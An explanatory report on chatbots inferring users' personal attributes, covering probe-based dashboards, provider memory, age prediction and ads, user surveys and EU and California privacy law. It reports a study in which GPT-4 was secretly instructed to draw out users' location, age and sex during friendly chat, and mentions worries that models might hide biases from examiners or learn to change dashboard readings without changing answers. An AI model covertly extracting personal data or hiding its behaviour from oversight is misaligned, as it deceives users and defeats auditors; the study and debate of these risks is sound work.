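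Removing obvious personal details from text only partly protects the people who wrote it. Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out details such as places, ages, dates and organisations, and GPT-4 still inferred the location correctly about 55% of the time. On the easiest cases, where the text gave the answer more or less directly, accuracy across the attributes they tested fell from 85% to 44%. On cases of medium difficulty, it fell only from 78% to 64%, because the clues were often in slang or context that the tool did not remove.

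A chatbot can also try to draw out this information. In another test, GPT-4 had a hidden instruction to find out where its conversation partner lived, and the partner's age and sex, while chatting pleasantly. Over 224 conversations with simulated users who were told to reveal none of this, it was right 60% of the time about location, 50% about age and 68% about sex. The location result is more worrying than the result for sex, which guessing would get right about half the time. But GPT-4 also played the users, and real people who are being cautious may behave differently.

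Models have improved a great deal since then, but newer studies use different material, so they don't update the 85.5% figure. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Google's Gemini was given only the ads people had seen online. It picked the right age bracket 41% of the time, about double the 21% that would come from always choosing the most common bracket, and its guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. It did poorly on income. *Position* (2025) describes an April 2025 trend in which people uploaded photos of dim bars and street corners to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models often identified the locations.

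A stronger model still needs evidence, as Kimi K2.6's weak results on PRISM showed, and a long chat history provides more of it. Monteiro and colleagues had a language model read an average of 208 messages from each participant's ChatGPT history, and it produced 411 inferences per person. Participants rated only about 12 of these each, so the accuracy of the rest is unknown.

Several guesses that each reveal little can together identify a person. Staab and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few facts, such as location, gender and date of birth, were enough to single out half the US population.

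Anyone who obtains a user's text can infer these attributes without a dashboard or access to the chatbot's activations. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), fairly simple classifiers inferred sensitive traits from PANDORA, the Reddit collection that Chen and colleagues used to test TalkTuner's gender probes.

### What providers derive and keep

ChatGPT's memory includes much more than the facts a user asks it to remember. Since April 2025 it has drawn on all past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. Depending on plan and region, it can also use uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details, including some considered "unsuitable for the summary". The list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete.

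OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, a separate system, to consumers in January 2026. It estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if so, restricts content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the user's stated age, the age of the account and the times and patterns of use among the inputs. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person discusses. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up. If it's wrong, she can send a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company, which passes her date of birth or an age estimate to OpenAI. OpenAI then stops predicting her age, but she has had to disclose more accurate personal information to correct the mistake.

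According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company started testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and had launched them in five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, by August. The ads appear on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI always uses the current conversation to help choose an ad, and users can decide whether it also uses past chats and memory. The table covers the three features, with details of the ad controls taken from OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

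| Feature | Main inputs | What the user can see | What continues after she opts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Past chats, saved facts, files, connected apps | A partial summary and partial sources | The old chats stay; limited safety uses continue |
| Age prediction | Topics, times of use, account age, stated age | "Under 18" or "18 or older" | OpenAI holds a verified age instead |
| Personalised ads | Current and past chats, memory, ad clicks | Ad history and topics | Ads still follow the current chat |

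OpenAI's descriptions of these features don't mention reading activations. Memory seems to work at least partly with text. *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, found saved memories in the system prompt, written as ordinary sentences. OpenAI doesn't explain how it extracts the topic of a conversation, so it could be reading activations somewhere, but no such use is publicly known in these three products.

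Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and OpenAI says it never gives them conversations or personal details. But if an ad appears mainly in chats about retiring abroad, the advertiser can guess why someone clicked on it. OpenAI has promised guardrails against very narrow targeting, which would limit such guesses. To advertise itself elsewhere, OpenAI also shares identifiers and facts such as whether a user signed up for the free plan with marketing partners, unless the user opts out.

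Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see, starting that December. Data can also flow the other way. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that Google and Meta reserve the right to use data from their other services to train models or personalise their chatbots.

King and colleagues read 28 privacy documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, though for Amazon they had to rely on a notice in the chat window. Every company seems to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. For other chats, Google's default retention period was 18 months, while Anthropic's was five years for users who allow training and 30 days for those who don't.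 Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from chats before training, and Staab and colleagues' results suggest that a lot of personal information remains after such details are removed.

A company that stores the text has little need to store an inferred age, because it can run a better model over the same text later.

Other companies may receive some of the text too. In *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded where the websites sent data. Seventeen sent data to at least one outside company. Fifteen shared the conversation's address or identifier, which shows that a particular chat took place but not what it contained. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a "session replay" service that records what appears on a web page so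 developers can see how people use it.

Meta AI, Gemini and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. This is less reassuring for Meta AI and Gemini, because Meta and Google run their own advertising businesses. Jazlan and colleagues tested one prompt in Chrome and did not cover mobile apps, so they may have missed some sharing. The private modes they tried substantially reduced third-party tracking.

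### What users expect

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Most respondents (82%) called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents doubted that theirs would stay private. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT about health and 35% about their finances.

The participants also rated 9,000 short scenarios in which someone shared their chats. Tran and colleagues varied the recipient, the purpose, the location, the kind of conversation, whether the user had consented, and whether someone had anonymised the chats or removed identifying details. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of details detectably changed the ratings. Sharing chats for advertising scored less than one point below sharing them to improve the user's experience, a difference well within the margin of error.

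Tran and colleagues infer that people care more about procedure than about who gets the data, but the effects of procedure are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, sharing chats without telling the user lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points compared with asking first, and leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2. In the model's baseline scenario, a hospital received chats with the user's consent and with identifying details removed, and the predicted rating was still only 41. Even with these safeguards, most people would probably have preferred that the chats not be shared.

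The survey asked about conversations, not about attributes inferred from them. Someone who agrees to share a recipe chat hasn't obviously agreed to share the income that a model guessed from the ingredients. A builder can't treat consent to store chats as consent to store dashboard readings. Seven of TalkTuner's 19 participants raised privacy concerns, which suggests that users wouldn't equate the two either.

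### What a dashboard adds

TalkTuner turns activations that the software would normally discard into readable labels, such as "lower class". Someone who stole a table of these labels could list every user the software took for a child or a poor person, without reading any conversations. The table would also keep wrong labels, even if the software corrected them two messages later, and they would look like facts about the users.

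#### Where the software computes the reading

The safest arrangement is to run the chatbot and the probes on the user's own computer, which is possible with an open model of TalkTuner's size. A hosted chatbot could instead send the activations to the user's device and run the probes there. Each reading uses 5,120 numbers, about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each, so reading four attributes would add about 40 kilobytes per turn.

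The provider of a hosted chatbot would still have the conversation and could run its own probe. Steering has to happen where the model runs, so a user who pins "older adult" must tell the server, and her choice may be a more reliable clue to her age than the reading was. The activations would also need protection in transit and on the device, since they contain information about more than the panel's attributes.

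#### Discarding and logging

If the readings have to pass through a server, the software can delete the activations and scores once the panel has updated, which protects against a leak of stored labels. But anyone with the conversation, the model and the probe can calculate the same scores again, so deleting the readings achieves little if the chats are kept for five years.

A builder may also log readings by accident. Session replay records whatever is on the page, so on the sites that sent conversation text to Clarity, a label beside the chat showing the user's inferred class could have been sent too. The builder needs to exclude the panel from replay tools, error reports and usage statistics, and should never put readings in a page's title or address. Kimi put the user's prompt in the page title, and Google's advertising tags collected it. The builder can't control screenshots or browser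 extensions. Jazlan and colleagues cite earlier work that found AI browser extensions sharing page content and prompts with trackers.

#### Advertising

A promise not to share readings with advertisers should also cover the company's own use of them. OpenAI's ad system can use past chats to select an ad without giving the advertiser those chats. A dashboard provider could likewise use a user's inferred class to select ads and truthfully say that it shared nothing. Banning any use of the readings for advertising would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop an ad system from inferring class separately from the conversation.

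#### Asking first, and switching off

Some attributes should stay off until the user asks for them. TalkTuner adds a separate sentence for each reading, so the software can skip the class reading completely instead of calculating it and hiding the result. A builder who adds to the original four attributes has more to consider. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) gives its simulated users 24 attributes, including five close to sensitive categories: race, Hispanic origin, disability, health insurance and military service. Ordinary attributes can also stand in for sensitive ones. Readings of low income and older age together may suggest that someone lives on a state pension.

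If the display is opt-in, people who don't know that a chatbot might make assumptions about their class have no reason to switch it on. The setting could include a sentence explaining that this might happen, without revealing any inference about the user. Agreeing to see an inference once should not count as agreeing to have it saved.

Users also need a switch that stops the dashboard from calculating their attributes, with a label that makes clear it does more than close the panel. The switch can't stop the chatbot itself from inferring those attributes. A woman who turns off the gender reading may keep getting answers that assume she is a man, and the screen will no longer show that assumption.

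#### Children and shared devices

An age reading might help protect a child, but a list of accounts marked "child" would be useful to anyone who wanted to find children. A provider that needs an age check can keep a single adult-or-minor setting and discard the detailed scores. When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the safer experience, which protects more children but restricts some adults.

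The display should be separate from any age-based restrictions on what the chatbot will answer. If the two were connected, a child who could watch the age reading while typing would soon learn which phrases produce "adult". She wouldn't even need those phrases if pinning the reading to "adult" lifted the restrictions. Keeping the systems separate prevents both workarounds, though a determined teenager can still learn by trial and error what the chatbot will answer.

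Parents are a risk as well as a safeguard. A teenager who is questioning her gender may not want a parent to see what the panel shows, whether or not it's right. OpenAI's parental controls let parents manage some settings but don't give them access to conversations. A dashboard could likewise withhold its readings from parents, although a parent who picks up the teenager's unlocked phone could still see them.

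On a shared device, the panel should start closed, and the software shouldn't restore old readings when someone reopens a chat. Links to a shared conversation should leave out the readings, just as ChatGPT's shared links leave out memory sources. Even so, a flatmate who reads the messages may be able to infer the same attributes from them. Features tied to an account can also mix information from several people. If a grandson does his homework on his grandmother's account, the provider may start treating her as a teenager.

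### Why hiding or pinning does not delete

Hiding a reading on the dashboard doesn't change the text the chatbot receives or the activations it computes. Similarly, selecting "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT's memory reduces future references to a fact, but OpenAI states that this doesn't delete the fact's source.

Pinning does change the activations, though it adds to them and removes nothing. Take two users whose activations lie at −2 and 3 along the "upper class" direction, in invented numbers. If the software adds 8 to both, they move to 6 and 11. A probe along that direction would now score both at nearly 100%, but they are still 5 apart. In general, for activations a and b and an added vector N·v,

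(a + N·v) − (b + N·v) = a − b

Someone who knew about the addition could subtract it, or move the probe's cutoff, and tell the two users apart as easily as before. TalkTuner repeats the addition in ten layers. The computation between those layers may widen or narrow the gap between the two users, but no step in the method erases it.

Deleting the direction, as Yan and colleagues did, goes further, though copies of the attribute may survive elsewhere. The deletion also affects only the computation in which it is applied. If the user turns it off for her next message, the network can infer her class again from what she wrote earlier. The chatbot's own replies may also help it do this, because if it recommended budget hotels after inferring that she was poor, that recommendation is still in the conversation.

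To remove the information, a user therefore has to remove the words that reveal it, wherever copies exist. Starting a new chat helps only if the chatbot's memory doesn't bring back details from the old one. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, so the user has to delete both, along with any file or connected app that contains the same fact. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. If a company has already trained a model on the chat, it may go on benefiting from the data after deleting the original, as King and colleagues point out.

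## Deciding what to disclose, to whom and under which rules

A provider that can read what its chatbot infers about users could open the system to auditors, publish results for groups of users, or only tell people that their answers may be tailored, instead of showing every user the inferences.

| Disclosure | What the developer must build | What the recipient can check |
|---|---|---|
| Each user sees her own readings | Tested probes and a live display | Whether a reading is true of her |
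| Auditors get access | A secure way to run test conversations and to read and change activations | Whether the attribute is decodable, whether the chatbot uses it, and how often readings are right for volunteers |
| The public sees results for groups | Repeatable tests with published prompts | Whether the same prompts produce the same differences |
| Users see a notice about tailoring | A sentence in the interface, and evidence that it is true | Very little, beyond trying different versions of a request |

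A live display needs probes that outperform a baseline using only the conversation's text and that have a known accuracy on real users. A woman who sees "male" on the display knows the reading is wrong, but she can't tell whether the chatbot inferred that she was a man or the probe misread the activations. Many people use a chatbot inside another company's app, which receives only the text of each reply. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested in 2023 that providers send internal data along with the text, as a separate stream or as markup inside the reply, and let each app decide how to show it.

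An auditor could test whether a chatbot's inference about a user's gender affects its answers, for example by deleting the gender direction from the model's activations and checking whether the answers change. She can use invented users or paid volunteers, so she doesn't need to read customers' chats. Anyone can run this test on an open model, and Weaver reports that participants in the Berkman Klein Center's 2025 workshop proposed policy incentives for companies to open theirs. With a closed model, the auditor also has to know that she is testing the version customers use. She can send the same requests to the public service and compare the answers, but random variation would hide small differences, so she depends partly on the provider's records.

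Published results spare users from interpreting anything, but averages can hide a problem. Suppose a chatbot suggests salaries that are $2,000 lower for women than for men in engineering, and $2,000 higher in nursing. If the test contains equally many requests for each job, the average difference is zero. A useful report would give separate results for each job and for each cue testers used to signal gender. In a student essay, *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, Ogbogu (2026) proposes that companies publish impact assessments covering how far a system infers sensitive attributes, the risk of discriminatory outcomes and possible misuse. Independent reviewers would check these assessments.

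A notice such as "answers may depend on what the system infers about you" is easy to add, can't mislabel anyone and reveals nothing personal to a flatmate who sees it, but it is too general to show a user which answers to question. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compares what five chatbot providers disclose about their use of conversations. He argues that warning people not to share sensitive information is not enough while the product keeps inviting them to share it, and that such warnings risk shifting responsibility onto users. A vague notice about tailoring has a similar weakness. A more specific notice, such as "In our tests, mentioning a job search lowered the suggested salary", would give the user something to act on, but the developer would have to run the tests first.

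### The case for showing users

Zittrain wants users, "or their proxies", to be able to see how a chatbot's behaviour changes with its stereotypes of them. In the passages from *The Atlantic* that Slashdot quotes, he argues that this would draw attention to disparities that would otherwise go unnoticed. He adds that if nobody can find out how a model works, people can only accept or reject its behaviour as a whole.

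He also worries about how companies will use what people tell chatbots. People tell a chatbot things they would never type into a search engine, and he sees no policy or practice governing how companies use this information. He imagines a car dealership whose chatbot helps a customer choose a car. By the end of the conversation, the model may have a firm and possibly accurate estimate of how much she is willing to spend. A customer who could see that estimate might bargain harder or leave.

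Zittrain therefore proposes that the public "ask or demand" that operators share basic information about what their models "believe" about users, and perhaps let users correct it. Asking will probably not work with the car dealer, who profits if the customer doesn't know. In an excerpt published by the Berkman Klein Center, Zittrain writes that people can try to make a model "believe" something different to the extent that they can accurately measure its generalisations and stereotyping. His proposal thus depends on accurate readouts.

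Harvard Magazine describes a chatbot whose answers favored a smaller government after the user claimed to be a conservative man, and a larger one after the user claimed to be a liberal woman. According to the article, showing users what the model infers about their politics would help them understand that such answers aren't objective. Users who have just stated their politics may guess this already, so the display would be more useful when the chatbot has inferred their politics from, say, a question about farming subsidies.

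Viégas and Wattenberg argue in their 2025 essay that it is hard to agree on standards or safety limits for AI systems while the systems' internal processes stay hidden from users. They compare dashboards to the artificial horizon and the altimeter, which made flying much safer in the early 20th century, and suggest that steerable dashboards may be especially important for children and other vulnerable users.

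The comparison with speed limits is imperfect because every speedometer measures the same physical quantity, while a class score of 91% depends on the builder's categories, training conversations and regularisation. A legal limit on such scores would therefore mean something different for each chatbot. A regulator could more easily set limits on differences in the chatbot's answers, such as the salaries it suggests.

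### Objections and replies

An unreliable dashboard reading may do more harm than no reading, because a user may accept it as the explanation for a bad answer and stop looking for the real cause. Viégas and Wattenberg reply that an unstable model of the user is more important to display. If the system switches between treating the user as a child and as an adult, she can see this and clarify her age.

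This reply works for readings that visibly waver, but users get no such warning when a reading is steady, confident and wrong. TalkTuner's training on invented users could easily produce readings like that. The reply is therefore a much stronger argument for showing how uncertain a tested probe is than for displaying a probe whose accuracy on real people is unknown.

Viégas and Wattenberg accept that labels can also offend, and borrow three questions that people are supposed to ask before speaking: is it true, is it necessary, and is it kind? In a conversation about gifts, the label "lower class" may be untrue, unnecessary and unkind. The dashboard could instead display "Suggesting gifts under $30", which would show the user how the assumption affects her without naming a class.

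A developer who hides every unpleasant inference would hide the ones that matter most. Viégas and Wattenberg would prominently display any sign that the system is judging the user negatively, as a car has a special light for low fuel. Hiding such a judgement spares the user's feelings, but the judgement may still affect the answers she gets.

Some users would abuse the readings. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that malicious actors could use dashboards to cause harm. Viégas and Wattenberg compare the risk to that of a speedometer, which tempts some drivers to see how fast the car can go but is still worth having for safety.

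This comparison works better for some attributes than for others. Pinning "older adult" gives an attacker little that he couldn't get by typing "I'm 70". Holmov and colleagues' method provides a reading of whether the user means well. Showing that reading is more dangerous, because an attacker could reword a harmful request until the reading improved. A developer could give it to auditors and keep it off the public display.

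The workshop participants also worried that models might start hiding their biases if they knew people were examining them. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest that a readout gives people information about a system that the system itself may not have, and that social norms, such as one against telling a robot its own emotions, could preserve this advantage. Their proposal to embed readings in the reply could undermine that advantage, because the chatbot would receive its own readings as part of the conversation unless the developer removed the markup first. Developers would also have to avoid training the chatbot to produce better-looking readings, since it could learn to change the readings without changing its answers.

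The last objection is that testing a chatbot's answers protects users better than exposing its internals. A bad answer harms a user whatever caused it, and outcome tests can detect it even when a dashboard shows nothing unusual. These tests also work on closed chatbots, create no sensitive labels about real users, and leave the checking to experts. Ogbogu partly agrees. He argues that rights to see, correct and delete data suit stored records better than a model's ability to infer, and that companies should bear responsibility. But he doesn't argue against dashboards, and the audits he wants would measure what a model can infer as well as the resulting discrimination.

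A defender of dashboards can answer that an audit covers only the questions someone thought to test and describes groups, so a car buyer can't use it to learn what the dealer's chatbot currently assumes about her budget. Access to the model's internals also helps developers fix problems. If women get lower salary suggestions, the developer needs to know whether the cause is their inferred gender, their job searches or something else before trying to remove it.

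For salary, credit and medical advice, outcome tests should come first, because they measure the harm directly and don't rely on a probe. That is a reason to require these tests, but not to forbid a well-tested display.

### Profiling, sensitive data and automated decisions

A provider that chooses to disclose nothing may still have legal duties. The main law in the EU is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Four of its provisions bear directly on inferred attributes:

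- Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as her economic situation, health, interests or behaviour.
- Article 9 bans the processing of special categories of data, with exceptions such as explicit consent. They include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation.
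- Article 15 lets people find out whether an organisation is processing data about them, and obtain the data along with information about the processing.
- Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for example where a contract makes the decision necessary.

Running a probe to estimate a user's class almost certainly counts as profiling, because the provider is evaluating her economic situation. It is less clear whether it counts as profiling when a chatbot's activations carry traces of her class while it writes a recipe. The provider could argue that nothing is evaluating her, but if her inferred class changed the ingredients, she could reply that the system used her data to decide what she can afford.

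Article 9 of the GDPR treats race and political orientation as special categories of data, but none of TalkTuner's four attributes. An ordinary label can still become sensitive in combination with other facts. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An official body published the declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing data that can indirectly disclose sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

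A chatbot provider could face a similar situation if a user mentions her wife and the software saves the label "female". An error by the probe wouldn't necessarily exempt the provider from the Article 9 ban, because the same court held in a 2023 judgment on Meta that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

It is settled that data can be sensitive because of what people can deduce from them, but how far this extends to chatbots is disputed. A capable model can deduce something about health, religion or politics from many long conversations, so a broad reading would bring a large share of all chats under Article 9. A provider would prefer a reading that covers only deductions somebody actually makes. Even then, a probe built to detect race or politics would probably fall under Article 9.

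Gender raises the different question of whether the provider needs to infer it at all. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, a review of EU judgments from 2025, describes a case in which a railway made customers choose a title such as "Mr" or "Mrs" when buying a ticket online. The court found that this broke the rule of data minimisation, because the railway didn't need the title to provide the journey. By analogy, a provider that decodes every user's gender by default would have to explain why its service needs that information. A display the user asked for would be easier to justify.

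The right to an explanation is stronger for automated decisions. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet later gave her information suggesting that her credit was good. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that they must be able to understand which of their data the system used.

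The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that a company could meet this duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. A formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet it, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that a company claiming a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

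TalkTuner's regenerated answers look similar to the comparison the court suggested, but pinning "male" changes the model's activations, while the court referred to changes in the personal data. A provider would come closer to the court's comparison by changing the user's details in the text, running each version several times, and reporting whether the decisions differed.

Most chatbot answers, such as gift suggestions, probably fall outside this rule because they aren't decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. A chatbot that refuses a loan without human involvement would fall within it. If a bank employee makes the formal decision but relies on the chatbot's assessment, the rule may still apply. *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under the earlier SCHUFA ruling, a probability score can itself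 be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. It is debatable whether a salary suggestion could also qualify if an applicant follows it closely, since she makes the final choice herself.

### California and the EU AI Act

In a March 2022 opinion, California's Attorney General concluded that the California Consumer Privacy Act gives consumers a right to see inferences that a business has generated about them internally, even from public information. The right applies only if the business drew the inference from a kind of personal information listed in the act and used the inference to create a profile of the consumer. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm, but it can't withhold an inference merely by asserting that the inference is a trade secret.

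A saved label such as "female, high income" in an advertising profile seems to meet both conditions. Activations that influence one answer and then disappear less clearly meet them, because the business may not have created a profile. A 2024 amendment to the act could help the user, because it specifies that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. The Attorney General's opinion doesn't bind the courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

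Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty doesn't require providers to reveal what a chatbot has inferred about its user, or even that it tailors its answers.

Article 50 also requires organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it. Both terms refer to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice. The requirement therefore seems not to cover a probe that reads a chatbot's activations from typed messages, though it might cover a voice chatbot that infers age or gender from the sound of the user's speech.

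The act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, including some used for hiring and credit scoring. Providers must give the organisations that use these systems enough information to interpret the output. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, which include hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the information will go first to the employer or bank, not to the applicant.

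### A user asks which gender the chatbot inferred

If a woman in Lisbon asks her chatbot's provider which gender the chatbot inferred for her, the information she can get under the GDPR depends mainly on what the provider has kept.

| What the provider has | Is it her personal data? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The label "male, 80%", saved with her account | Yes | Settled |
| A chat in Portuguese that addresses her as a man | Yes | Settled |
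| Saved activations that nobody has decoded | Probably | Legal argument |
| The chat, but no saved activations or label | The chat is; there is no separate record of her gender | Legal argument if she asks the provider to recreate one |

The right of access is easiest to apply to the saved label. In C-203/22, the Court of Justice noted that this right could extend to the credit profile, and that the GDPR also covers personal data that a company generates. She could also ask the provider to correct the label, although the provider might argue that "male, 80%" accurately records what its classifier calculated. The right of access covers stored text just as clearly, including any summary of past chats like the one Schneier describes. She may already find the answer to her question in her old conversations if the chatbot used masculine forms.

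Neither C-184/20 nor C-203/22 concerned a neural network's activations, so the third row depends on more general principles. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an exam script, the Court of Justice held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to her. The saved activations come from the woman's messages, affected the chatbot's answers to her and are stored in a file under her account. She can also argue that data don't have to be readable to be personal, just as a recording of her voice would still be about her if nobody at the company understood Portuguese.

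The provider could reply that the numbers do not amount to a statement about her gender until someone trains a probe, and that two probes might give different results. On this view, the label "male" would come partly from the conversations used to train the probe.

She is probably right that the activations are personal data, since they are closely tied to her messages and account. But the provider has the better argument that they don't yet contain an inferred gender it can report. Article 15 gives her access to data the provider is processing, which doesn't obviously include a right to a new analysis.

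She might then receive only the numbers. For a model with 40 layers and 5,120 numbers per layer, at two bytes each, a full record takes about 0.4 megabytes per word or word fragment, or about 400 megabytes for a conversation of a thousand. She could object that she can't use the numbers, and that the Court of Justice has confirmed that information provided under Article 15 must be intelligible. The provider could respond that decoding them with a probe would give her a clear statement that might be false. Existing rulings don't settle whether the provider must decode the numbers to make them intelligible.

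Decoding changes the legal position because once the software calculates "male, 80%" and links it to her account, a new piece of personal data exists, even if the software deletes it a second later. If she had asked about her politics instead, running the probe would probably count as processing special-category data, and the provider would need her explicit consent or another exception. A request meant to protect her privacy could thus lead the provider to create a sensitive label it didn't have before.

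If the provider has discarded the activations, it has none to hand over. The GDPR's introductory text advises organisations against keeping personal data solely to answer possible requests. The provider could recreate the activations by running the same model on the saved chat, but being able to produce data is arguably different from holding it.

The answer may also differ for an auditor who receives the activations without the woman's name. *EDPS v SRB*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in September 2025, concerned an EU agency that had passed coded data from a bank's shareholders and creditors to another organisation. The court held that such data aren't always personal data for the recipient, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025). The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation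 defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*. An auditor who can't trace the activations to anyone may therefore fall outside the GDPR, while the provider remains within it. This would be harder to argue if the auditor also received the conversation or could reconstruct identifying details from the activations.

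In its reply, the provider should give the woman in Lisbon her chats and any saved memory or advertising label that mentions her gender, and tell her whether it stores or decodes activations. If it agrees to run a probe for her, it should describe the result as the probe's estimate and tell her how often the probe is wrong about real users.
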